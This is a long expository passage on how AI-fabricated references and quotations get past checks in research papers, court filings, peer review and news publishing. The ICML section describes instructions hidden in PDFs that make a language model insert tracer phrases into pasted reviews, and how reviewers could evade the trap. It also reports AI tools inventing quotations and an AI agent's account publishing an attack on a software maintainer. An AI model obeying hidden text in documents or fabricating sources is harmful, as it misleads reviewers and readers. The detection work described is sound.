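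*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference, half of them at the most recent conference. The organisers of ACL, one of the three, then checked the final versions of papers for 2026. Badalova and Mayr report that they found references to non-existent work in more than 100 papers that reviewers had already accepted.

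Conferences ask reviewers to judge the science and seldom tell them to look up references. The same is true of arXiv's moderators, who let through an estimated 78.8 per cent of non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with their published journal versions and found that 85.3 per cent of those references remained. Everyone who handles a paper can reasonably assume that its authors have checked their sources, and co-authors can assume the same of each other. Fabrication is less common in papers with larger teams, which may mean that an extra author sometimes checks.

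In July 2026, PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the researchers who wrote it had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references. They submitted the result without checking it, and most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. An ordinary reference manager would have fetched the right details from the PubMed numbers. Editors and reviewers also let the commentary through, and it stayed in print for nine months.

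A reviewer with only a few minutes could start with recent and little-known works. *GhostCite* found that models invented about 28 per cent of references when asked for publications from 2000 and almost 99 per cent when asked for ones from 2025. It also found that they reproduced famous titles more reliably.

### Court filings and consultants' reports

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York over an injury. His lawyer asked ChatGPT for precedents and put several invented cases into a brief in 2023. Neither he nor the colleague who signed the brief had read the cases. The airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find them. When the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered copies, the first lawyer went back to ChatGPT and submitted the text it generated. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars.

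This check worked, though late, because opposing lawyers are paid to find faults. Few peer reviewers have any such reason to look. Even in court, the check is less reliable when the other side has no lawyer or is equally careless. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions about invented material in court filings. It already listed hundreds by the end of 2025, but it can include only cases in which somebody noticed. Large firms make these errors too. Zhao and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report of April 2026 in which Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known American firms, attributed errors in a filing to AI hallucinations.

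Castel attached one of the invented judgments, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his own decision as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, the legal database Lexis later displayed the case. The same problem occurs in science, because Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, even if it has never found the works. Zhao and colleagues report that a growing number of these entries match no real publication. A reader who finds an entry may conclude that the source exists, so the check has to end with someone opening the source.

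Usually no opposing lawyer or outside reviewer checks a consultancy report. In 2025 Deloitte gave Australia's employment department a review of an automated system for penalising welfare recipients, under a contract worth about 440,000 Australian dollars. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, read the published report and noticed that it cited works his colleagues had never written. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of a language model, and repaid the last instalment of its fee.

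Deloitte's reviewers and the officials who accepted the report could each have found the false references with a library search. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood. That may be true, but if the conclusions didn't depend on the references, readers can fairly ask what evidence supported them.

Retraction Watch found at least 14 false references in a World Bank paper on obesity, and journalists found some in the US government's 2025 report on children's health. Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in government, law and business than in science, because nobody maintains an index of the claims in a policy memo. That is plausible, but no one has measured it.

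### Whether newer models remove the problem

Better models may make some of this checking unnecessary. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* reports that *Nature* covered an analysis of 20 models in which the newest ones almost never attributed information to non-existent papers. The analysis was a blog post and was not peer reviewed. Legal research tools have also improved, and LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) mocks people who still use an outdated study to argue against these tools.

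By contrast, Topaz's team asked models without web search for medical references in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), and even the five released in 2026 invented 35.3 per cent of them. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of the 26, at 10.2 per cent, but declined to answer about half the time. Access to search might explain much of the difference between the two studies, as might the questions each team asked.

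Neither result removes the need to check references. Many people use older or free models, as Topaz has pointed out, and a publisher can't tell which model an author used or whether it had web access. A model that searches the web can also pick up an invented reference that someone else has published.

### Penalties

Editors disagree about whether to retract a paper with an invented reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argued in a commentary on the *Lancet* audit that journals should, because authors are responsible for everything they sign and retraction would make others more careful. Topaz would retract only where the invented references are central to the conclusions. He considers many of the other cases honest mistakes, and 91 per cent of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. His rule is fairer to authors,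 but it requires an editor to judge how much each reference matters, which takes far more time than confirming that it doesn't exist.

Some organisations penalise the author as well as the paper, as arXiv does with its one-year bans. In South Korea, a researcher whose government-funded study had errors in 17 of about 40 references received a three-year ban on journal publications, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*. American courts can fine lawyers. A lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it personally, so a judge can hold that lawyer responsible even when a junior colleague or a chatbot wrote the text.

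These penalties can only deter people who expect someone to notice. At the time of the PNAS audit, journals had retracted two of the 619 affected papers. Harsher penalties would not change those odds much, but a lookup at submission would catch many of the same references before publication. It would also be unfair to punish anyone solely because a program flagged a reference, since the five programs flagged many sound ones.

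Taylor & Francis, a large academic publisher, told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts with suspicious references back to their authors, and usually rejects a manuscript if more than a small proportion of its references are suspicious. Authors are best placed to clear up false alarms, because an author who has read the source can supply a link or a copy within minutes. The editor then has to examine only the unanswered queries.

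## Reviewing research papers

Checking whether a reference exists takes little judgment. Peer reviewers have the harder job of deciding whether a paper's methods are sound and its findings are worth publishing, and their decisions were inconsistent long before they could use language models.

### How reliable reviewers were before AI

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, divided their reviewers at random into two committees and sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to both. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that 166 papers completed the process and that the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of them, or 26 per cent. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists, so each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Random selection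 would have produced an overlap of about a quarter. The committees did better than chance, though not by a wide margin.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received more than five times as many submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent. Drawing lots would have produced 35 per cent disagreement. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review had been repeated. Some of the disputed papers were borderline, and the disagreement falls to 16 per cent if near misses count as agreement. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, and they reached opposite decisions. The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One picked 29 to highlight and the other picked 25, with only three in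 common.

Reviewing at the larger conference was about as consistent as at the smaller one, although the 2014 sample was too small to detect a modest change. This is mildly reassuring for organisers who must recruit thousands of new reviewers, as AAAI did.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to personal opinion. They split each score into a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own view of that paper. After removing leniency, they found that the other two parts each explained about half of the variation. Scores were related to later citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers, so reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. More agreement wouldn't necessarily mean better decisions, since two committees that accepted whichever papers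 had the most references would agree perfectly and choose badly. Reviewers who all consulted the same language model might likewise agree more without judging better.

An experiment at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, came closer to measuring *d*, a reviewer's chance of finding an error. Researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three reports of medical trials and invited 607 reviewers to read them. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each report, and on average they found between 2.6 and 3.0 of its nine major errors.

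A single reviewer therefore found about three in ten of the major errors. Three independent reviewers would together find about two-thirds, or fewer if they all tended to notice the same obvious errors. These figures may slightly understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws can recommend rejection without listing the rest. Reviewers did even worse in a machine learning experiment cited by Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Only one of 79 reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted.

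Training reviewers hardly helped. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a *BMJ* trial in which reviewers who used a self-teaching package found more errors, but the gain didn't last. Reviewers at the *BMJ* spent an average of just under two hours on each manuscript, so haste alone doesn't explain what they missed.

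### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

The ICLR conference publishes its reviews, and in November 2025 authors began posting some that seemed to come from a language model. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* collects several examples. One reviewer complained of too much empty space in a paper, probably because a model had failed to read the figures and treated them as blank. Another wrote that important information was missing, although the paper included it, and the authors withdrew their submission. A third pasted in the model's introductory remarks along with its questions.

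Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, offered a reward for an analysis of all the ICLR reviews. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, took up the offer. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that the software sorted the reviews into five classes, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It put 15,899 in the last class, or 21 per cent of the 75,800 reviews reported by the Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa*. It detected some AI involvement in more than half of the reviews.

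The software could have flagged many reviews by mistaking ordinary academic prose for AI writing, so Pangram also ran it on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT was widely available. It wrongly classed about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI, one in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated. Even an error rate of one in 10,000 would explain only about eight of the 15,899 flagged reviews.

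This control doesn't show how many of those reviewers had formed their own opinion. In 2022 hardly anyone wrote rough notes and had a chatbot turn them into paragraphs, so the old reviews can't show how the software classifies such text. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often labelled human reviews as AI-written when a model had polished them. Pangram also has a commercial interest in the result, and Emi ends by calling on conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. But the company published its results for the individual reviews, which are public, so sceptics can check particular cases.

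Emi found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and he concluded that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. Some surely were, but the scores don't prove it, since lenient reviewers may use models more. Earlier analyses found that AI-written reviews were harsher.

An AI-written review might still be good, and authors could reasonably ask what they lose by receiving one. Emi cites the economist Alex Imas's argument that if models can judge papers well enough, organisers should run one openly and spare the reviewers. If they can't, a reviewer who submits a model's opinion as their own withholds the human judgment that authors expected, and a chair has to review the paper again to find out whether the review is any good. Individual reviewers at ICLR used a model in their place, although the conference had not decided to replace them and its records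 still listed a person for each review.

ICLR already required reviewers to disclose their use of language models and to take responsibility for the result. After the complaints, it asked authors to report bad reviews confidentially and had senior committee members examine them. Reviewers whose reports contained false claims or invented references risked having their own papers rejected. ICLR also said it would use detection software only to help people decide which suspect papers to examine, which is slow but avoids punishing anyone based on the software's output alone.

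### ICML's two policies

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. Its organisers then asked 500 past reviewers what they wanted for 2026, according to *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025). Only 74 replied, of whom about 40 per cent strongly preferred a ban and about 30 per cent strongly preferred to be allowed some use. The organisers decided to have both a rule banning use and a rule allowing some.

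ICML's conservative policy forbids reviewers from using language models at any stage, apart from incidental use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Under the permissive policy, a reviewer may upload the paper to a model that doesn't train on it, ask it about unfamiliar concepts and related work, and have it polish the finished review. The reviewer may not ask for a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors or a draft review. Both policies require reviewers to read the whole main text themselves.

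Authors could insist on the ban for their own paper if they were also willing to review under it, and they did so for 29 per cent of papers. Half of the reviewers said they would accept either policy, so the organisers could find enough people to review under the ban without assigning it to anyone who had asked for the permissive policy.

### How planted phrases expose a pasted review

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the ban. They compiled 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. In the paper's PDF, they hid an instruction that a person would not normally see, telling any language model to include both phrases in the review. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF and pasted the model's answer into the review form would usually paste the phrases too. Software searched the reviews for the phrases, and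 a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

An honest reviewer might use one of the 170,000 phrases by accident. To cause a false match, though, they would have to use both of the phrases drawn for that particular paper without having seen either. There are about 14 billion possible pairs. If a review happens to contain *m* of the phrases, the chance that the organisers drew two of those is

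*m*(*m* − 1) / (170,000 × 169,999)

For a review with eight of the phrases, the chance of a false match is about 1 in 500 million. If all roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained eight, the chance of any false match would be about 1 in 10,000, the figure the organisers report for their own test. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) stress in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* that the method makes no assumptions about how people write. Its low error rate comes from the random draw, whereas a text detector can mistake a person's natural style for a model's.

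The test exposed 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, or about 1 per cent of all reviews. The organisers deleted these reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool for using a model in more than half of their reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were serving as nominated reviewers for submitted papers, under the rule that authors must help with reviewing. The organisers rejected the 497 papers for which these reviewers had been nominated, about 2 per cent of all submissions.

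The method finds only careless use, because the model has to follow the instruction hidden in the PDF and the reviewer has to keep the sentences that contain the phrases. In the organisers' trials, most models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time. The method misses reviewers who question the model about the paper but write the review themselves, as well as those who find the instruction and remove it. It was public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period, so anyone who had heard of it could take precautions.

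### Objections to the penalties

NeurIPS also used hidden instructions in 2026, and some of its reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, argued that a trap which presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He had recommended rejecting a paper after he converted its PDF to another format and the hidden text became visible. He mistakenly thought the authors had planted it to influence AI reviewers, as some authors do, and changed his mind only after he found similar text in a second paper. NeurIPS says it tells reviewers who ask about the text not to penalise the paper, but this doesn't help if a reviewer never asks.

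Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, thinks that people blame reviewers too much because their failures are the easiest to see. argmin's blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* argues that conference reviewing was already meaningless. It says that organisers keep making the process more burdensome, which pushes people towards language models, and that next year's reviewers will look for hidden text before they upload anything. The post also claims that ICML rejected every paper a flagged reviewer had co-written, but the organisers say the penalty covered only submissions for which that reviewer had been nominated.

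Even the narrower penalty affected innocent co-authors, regardless of their paper's quality, though it does give research groups a reason to nominate someone conscientious. Deleting the reviews also meant that senior committee members had to look for replacements, while some reviewers whose papers had just been rejected might stop responding.

The organisers reply that the flagged reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use a model, and that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban. They say the punishment was for breaking that agreement, and that they made no judgment about the reviews or the reviewers' motives. Nihar Shah, who was responsible for scientific integrity at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers showed "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted reviews. Some flagged reviewers wrote to the organisers to accept responsibility.

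The reply is convincing about fairness to the reviewers, who had a choice of rules. It is a weaker defence of the check, because a reviewer who skims a paper and writes three dismissive sentences without AI breaks no AI rule. The organisers accept that they tested for only one of the many ways reviewers can fail.

### What the ICML experiment tested

ICML also ran a randomised experiment, reported by Kim and colleagues, several of whom helped to organise the conference. Among the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy, they switched a random tenth to the ban and compared the results.

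The policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. ICML accepted 27.0 per cent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 per cent of those under the permissive policy, and the mean scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 per cent longer. Senior committee members rated them slightly higher, but half of that difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for length. In a second comparison, they randomly assigned a policy to reviewers who had agreed to either one, and looked at 940 papers with reviews from both groups. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 5.5 per cent longer, with no difference in scores or rated quality.

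The experiment could have missed an effect of AI on reviewing, because it assigned rules and reviewers in both groups used models. In a sample of reviews, Pangram's software classed 52 per cent of those for papers under the ban as human-written, compared with 37 per cent for papers under the permissive policy, a difference of only about 15 reviews in 100. If using a model raised the score a reviewer gave by 0.2 points, the average scores under the two policies would differ by about 0.03 points, which the experiment could easily have missed.

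The ban also changed the behaviour only of reviewers willing to obey it. A reviewer inclined to paste in a whole AI-generated review may do so under either policy, so the comparison reveals little about the worst cases. Equal acceptance rates do not mean that the same papers were accepted. The two NeurIPS committees accepted almost the same number of papers but disagreed about half of them, so AI use could change which papers are accepted without changing how many.

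The result is still useful to an organiser choosing between the two rules, because authors who allowed the permissive policy had no measurable loss in average score or chance of acceptance.

### How many reviewers broke the ban

After the conference, Kim and colleagues sent an anonymous survey to everyone who had reviewed, except the people already caught. Of the 732 respondents who said they had worked under the ban, 165 admitted to using a model, or 22.5 per cent. The three measures of AI use give very different results:

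| Measure | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that contained both planted phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who reported any use of a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Sampled reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written | 48% | 63% |

The organisers' figure of 1 per cent is a share of all reviews, including those written under the permissive policy. Of the reviews written under the ban, 1.5 per cent were flagged. The share of reviewers flagged was higher, at between 4 and 5 per cent (506 of the roughly 11,000 people bound by the ban), because each person reviewed several papers and many had pasted AI output into only one or two of their reviews. Counting people in both cases therefore narrows the gap with 22.5 per cent.

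Most of the remaining difference arises because the methods detect different kinds of use. The survey asked about any use at any point. Among all respondents who used a model, 74 per cent had it edit or polish their own text and 67 per cent used it to understand the paper, and neither use necessarily leaves a planted phrase in the review. Reviewers in the permissive group had no reason to hide their use of a model, and nine in ten reported it, yet the phrases appeared in fewer than 3 per cent of their reviews.

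The two counts also cover different people, because the survey left out everyone the organisers had caught. All 165 respondents who admitted to using a model had therefore gone undetected.

The true share of rule-breakers could be well above or below 22.5 per cent. Only about 7 per cent of reviewers answered the survey, and those who had won awards for their reviews were overrepresented. Correcting for that overrepresentation raises the figure only to 23.3 per cent. Some people may not admit to breaking a rule even anonymously. Pangram's result suggests wider use, but some of the reviewers it flagged may have used only grammar tools that the ban allowed.

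Permissive rules were no easier to follow, and 36.5 per cent of reviewers under them reported at least one forbidden use of AI, such as asking for ideas for feedback (24 per cent), drafting part of the review (16 per cent) or identifying strengths and weaknesses (15 per cent). Reviewers who thought they might have gone beyond what was allowed often blamed their workload, lack of time or unclear rules. A few felt the review was no longer entirely theirs, and one said the model may have changed their final judgment.

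About three-quarters of users said that a model saved them time, and about the same share said it improved their reviews. Most also said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these self-reports are weak evidence, because people tend to overestimate the benefits of AI.

### What a chair or editor can do

A complete ban on AI in reviewing is the clearest rule, and two computer-vision conferences, CVPR and ECCV, chose it for 2026. It protects authors who don't want a technology company to have their unpublished work, and it changes behaviour even though many people break it. Among ICML reviewers who hadn't used a model, 62 per cent gave compliance with the policy as a reason. But in a 2025 ICML survey of past reviewers, about 40 per cent said that losing help with their writing would hamper them. Some of them might stop reviewing, which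 would be a problem for any conference that is short of reviewers.

Allowing limited AI use helps people who review in a second language. *Nature* and PNAS allow help with wording, and in 2025 NeurIPS also let reviewers ask a model to explain concepts. But limited permission is harder to enforce than a ban, because detectors can't reliably distinguish a polished review from a generated one. ICML's pair of policies accommodates more people's preferences and gives rule-breakers less of an excuse. However, running two policies takes more work, and about a tenth of the reviewers in the survey weren't sure which one had applied to them.

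Other venues focus on the review itself. ICLR and the language-modelling conference COLM require reviewers to disclose AI use and hold them responsible for what they submit. A reviewer who says an experiment is missing when it is on page four has failed at the job, whether or not they used AI. This approach also applies to careless reviews written without AI, and many survey respondents preferred it to policing which tools reviewers use.

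AI-assisted reviewing only works if someone compares the reviews with the papers. At ICML, area chairs do this. They are senior committee members who oversee the reviews of each paper. Nearly half of the area chairs who answered the survey had used a model themselves, often to summarise several reviews. If the reviews also came from a model, a paper could get a verdict without anyone having read it closely. Ratings of review quality are a poor safeguard. In a 2022 NeurIPS experiment, people gave higher marks to reviews that the researchers had padded with useless text.

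An organiser can also supply the model. NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* describes an experiment at the 2026 conference in which volunteers review papers without a model, with one they can use freely, or with one and structured guidance. The conference records every prompt and response, and area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which method the reviewer used. Supplying the model keeps manuscripts within a system that the conference controls. The record also shows whether a reviewer asked about a particular proof or just requested a verdict, but it doesn't cover what the reviewer did with another model elsewhere.

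None of these rules gives reviewers more time. Survey respondents most often asked conferences to assign fewer papers to each person and to match papers better with reviewers' expertise. Workload was a common reason for breaking the rules, so the case for assigning fewer papers is strong, but doing so requires more reviewers or fewer submissions.

A journal editor can check reviewers more closely than a conference chair can, because the editor chooses them one at a time. When inviting a reviewer, the editor can ask about AI use. If the report looks generic, the editor can write back with a question about a specific passage, which a reviewer who has read the paper can answer quickly. A chair with more than 24,000 submissions can do this only for a sample, and should choose it at random to learn how often reviewers haven't read the paper.

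## Editing and approving news and books

A news editor can question the reporter directly, but often has less than an hour to do it. Newsrooms have therefore always relied on reporters to get some facts right themselves, including the exact wording of quotes.

### What editors read and what they take on trust

The desk editor and copy editor who read a reporter's draft can find errors visible on the page, such as percentages that add up to 110 or a name spelled two ways. At some magazines, a fact-checker then checks the text line by line against the reporter's notes and recordings, and may phone the people quoted. Someone with the authority to publish gives the final approval.

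Daily news outlets rarely had fact-checkers. Their editors see the story but usually not the reporter's notes, so they can't tell whether a source said the exact words quoted. Skipping this check was reasonable while reporters took quotations from their own interviews and reading, because a wholly invented quotation usually meant that the reporter had lied, and reporters who lied risked their careers. Now an honest reporter can unknowingly copy an invented quotation from a chatbot's answer, so the reporter's honesty gives an editor less reason to trust the quotation.

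Publishers that have extra review stages sometimes skip them. In May 2025 the magazine *Wired* ran an article by "Margaux Blanchard", supposedly a freelance journalist, and later concluded that the story was an AI fabrication. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases for the British trade publication Press Gazette, reports that *Wired* admitted the article had not been properly fact-checked or read by a senior editor. Articles by first-time contributors should generally get both checks.

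### How invented quotations reached Ars Technica

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had turned down a pull request from an account that he identified as an AI agent, and a post attacking him then appeared on the account's website. He described the episode on his blog. The article cited that blog but attributed sentences to him that weren't in it, as 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported.

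Benj Edwards, one of the article's two reporters, later said he had been working in bed with a fever, according to Harrison Dupré in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. He wanted to add material from Shambaugh's post to an existing draft, so he tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract passages word for word. The tool would not process the post, which described harassment, and he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which he put in his notes and then in the article without checking it against the blog.

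Shambaugh suspected a different cause. His blog blocks AI tools, and according to PC Gamer he guessed that one had failed to open the page and made something up. Edwards's version should worry editors more, because in it ChatGPT had the genuine text and still returned different wording. A reporter who gives a model the source therefore still has to check every quotation it returns.

Ars Technica already had a written rule that allowed AI-generated material only if the site clearly labelled it and presented it as a demonstration. Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, said the article broke this rule. Edwards said he and his co-author had written the text themselves and that company policy forbade AI-generated articles. A reporter who thinks of the rule as a ban on AI-written articles could easily believe he was obeying it while using a model to collect quotations.

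Having a second author did not prevent the error either. Edwards said that his co-author, Kyle Orland, had no role in it, which also means that Orland did not catch it. Fisher's note attributed the error to a breach of policy and, as 404 Media quotes it, did not mention any editor assigned to check quotations against their sources. One of the false quotations was a measured remark about how hard it will become to distinguish human intent from machine output, so an editor reading for sense had no reason to question it. But the source was a public web page, and searching it for the sentence would have shown in less than a minute that it wasn't there.

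Shambaugh noticed and added a statement to his blog. Ars Technica withdrew the article later that Friday, according to 404 Media, but TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal to two days after publication. The accounts are consistent if the site removed the page within hours and posted Fisher's note on the Sunday. Fisher apologised to Shambaugh and said that a review of recent work had found no other cases. By 28 February the site had changed Edwards's biography to the past tense, and Harrison Dupré confirmed that it had dismissed him.

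The site then rewrote its rule. Reporters may no longer use AI tools to generate, extract or summarise anything that they attribute to a named source, whether as a quotation, a paraphrase or a description of someone's views. The new rule much more clearly covers what Edwards did than the old one. It still relies on reporters to follow it when they are ill or in a hurry, and the passages that Tobitt quotes don't require an editor to check.

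Other newsrooms made the same mistake that spring. *The New York Times* printed a quotation from Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, that was an AI tool's summary of his views. It included the word "turncoats", which he had not said, and the newspaper took more than two weeks to correct it. At the Danish newspaper *Berlingske*, a journalist asked an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from an earlier article without giving it the article. The tool made up the results, and the newspaper later removed seven paragraphs and corrected two more quotations. *Berlingske* already banned AI from writing articles, but the invented material got in because the newspaper allowed AI for research and summaries.

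### Why five rounds of editing missed 26 quotations

Peter Vandermeersch was editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC* and later ran the Irish division of its owner, Mediahuis. In 2026 he was the group's fellow for journalism and society and wrote a newsletter about the profession. In March the journalist Menno van den Bos reported that he could not verify quotations in 15 of the newsletter's 53 posts. Vandermeersch explained that he had summarised reports with AI tools and worked from the summaries, trusting them to be accurate. He had noticed late in 2025 that two posts contained invented quotations, but he didn't correct them. Mediahuis suspended him.

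Vandermeersch attributed remarks to eight people from a special issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), but none of the remarks appeared in it. He said he should have presented the words as paraphrases. One of the people he misquoted rejects this in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), because a paraphrase needs an original and there wasn't one. She also spent a good deal of time searching for a remark she might have made about "immersive knowledge". If nobody checks a quotation before publication, the person misquoted may have to check it afterwards.

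A personal newsletter needs no editor, but even a heavily edited book can contain faulty quotations. One example is Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects what people believe. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026), Rosenbaum says the book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Five days after it came out in May 2026, *New York Times* reporter Ben Mullin phoned him about a quotation. Rosenbaum later found 26 quotations that did not hold up.

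The quotations were wrong in different ways, according to The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. The technology journalist Kara Swisher had never said the words attributed to her. Two quotations attributed to a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett weren't in it, and she said they also got the science wrong. Meredith Broussard, who teaches at New York University, had made the remark attributed to her, but in a radio interview, not in the book that Rosenbaum cited. A quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre began with his own phrase and ended with one he did not recognise. McIntyre said the ideas fitted his work, so even an editor who knew that work well might have missed the false half.

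Rosenbaum says that editors and proofreaders challenged citations and caught web addresses that led nowhere, false DOIs and quotations without a source. The errors they missed were the ones that read smoothly. If he is right, the editors did check sources, but mainly where something already looked wrong.

The number of faulty quotations left suggests that each round missed the same ones. If every round had caught half of those remaining, one in 32 would have been left after five rounds. The manuscript would then have needed 832 faulty quotations at the start to end up with 26, but the whole book has little more than 400 citations. More probably, this kind of editing could hardly detect some of the faulty quotations, and a sixth round would have missed most of them too.

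Some of the errors may also have entered the book after the early rounds of editing. Rosenbaum says that AI tools altered quotations during editing, and he had used ChatGPT and Claude both for research and to refine the language. If an editor checks a quotation against its source in the second round, that check won't catch a change made in the fourth. Someone has to check the quotations after the last edit, or recheck each one that has changed.

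This is the author's own account, and he has an interest in showing that the editing was serious. BenBella Books, whose imprint published the book, did not answer questions from The New York Times. Landymore's *Man Humiliated by His AI Use Says He Just Can't Quit* describes several rounds of editing and fact-checking, but not who did the checking. Publishers usually have no contractual duty to check facts and rarely pay for it, according to beSpacific's *Nonfiction Book Publishers Aren't Remotely Ready for AI*. An author who hires a checker may spend 7,000 to 10,000 dollars, or about 18 to 25 dollars per citation for a book with 400 citations. That total is a lot for many authors, but little compared with the cost of cancelled events and a corrected edition.

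### Publishing without an effective editor

In these cases a reporter or author failed to check, and a more suspicious editor might have helped. Some publishers have set up their production so that editors have little chance to catch errors.

Press Gazette examined 15 British local news sites belonging to Times Intelligence Media Group and found six stories that confused a British place with a foreign place or company of the same name. London News North ran a story about a school in Enfield, Connecticut, that would become flats for older people. Enfield is also a district of north London. Standard Liverpool covered a permit for a mill in Utah because the company, Anfield Energy, shares its name with an area of Liverpool. Tribune Cambridge took a story about a Canadian singer from a news site in Cambridge, Ontario, less than two hours after it appeared there.

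The group promises in its terms and conditions that professional editors or journalists review and approve all material before publication. James Cracknell, who edits rival local papers in London, said that either nobody was checking or the people checking were "completely clueless". The group did not reply to Press Gazette, so outsiders don't know which is true. Software that copies any story containing a local place name would produce these mistakes. A Londoner who read the first two paragraphs of the Enfield story would probably have caught the mistake.

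A byline is supposed to tell readers who is responsible for a story. In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter in Ohio, discovered that Cleveland.com had published a story under her name while she was on her honeymoon. She had not written it or read it. The site said that somebody had added her name by mistake, and changed the byline to its Express Desk, which uses AI tools and says that staff review and edit the results. Staff may have edited this story, but whoever approved it did not notice that Durbin was away and had nothing to do with it, and the byline misled readers about who had done the reporting.

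Sometimes each organisation relies on another to do the editing. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. A freelancer had made the list with AI for King Features, a company that supplies ready-made material to newspapers. The *Sun-Times* admitted that its editors had not reviewed the section containing the list. King Features had a policy against AI-created content, but the freelancer hadn't disclosed that he used AI.

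Management at Politico, a news company in Washington, chose to give readers the output of two AI products without anyone editing it first. During the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024, the company posted AI-generated "Live Summaries" high on its home page. It also gave subscribers a tool that produced policy reports of about 500 words with citations to its journalists' work. The journalists' union, whose contract required human oversight and 60 days' notice of certain new AI tools, took the company to arbitration. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator ruled for the union and found that Politico had left errors in the summaries uncorrected.

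NewsGuild is a party to the dispute, so its account gives most room to the findings in its favour. The company has since agreed to close the report tool and not to bring back the summaries, according to *Politico agrees to shut down both AI tools at center of landmark arbitration*. The union could force this because its contract gave it a right to object. Journalists elsewhere who see the same errors can usually complain but not force a change.

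Before *The Washington Post* launched personalised podcasts in its app, with AI-generated hosts discussing its stories, testers judged whether each script was fit to publish. In three rounds, between 68 and 84 per cent of scripts failed, according to internal results that Tani (2025) obtained for *‘Iterate through’*. The internal review concluded that further small changes to the instructions were unlikely to help much. The product team still recommended a release, with a label saying that the feature was unfinished and could make mistakes.

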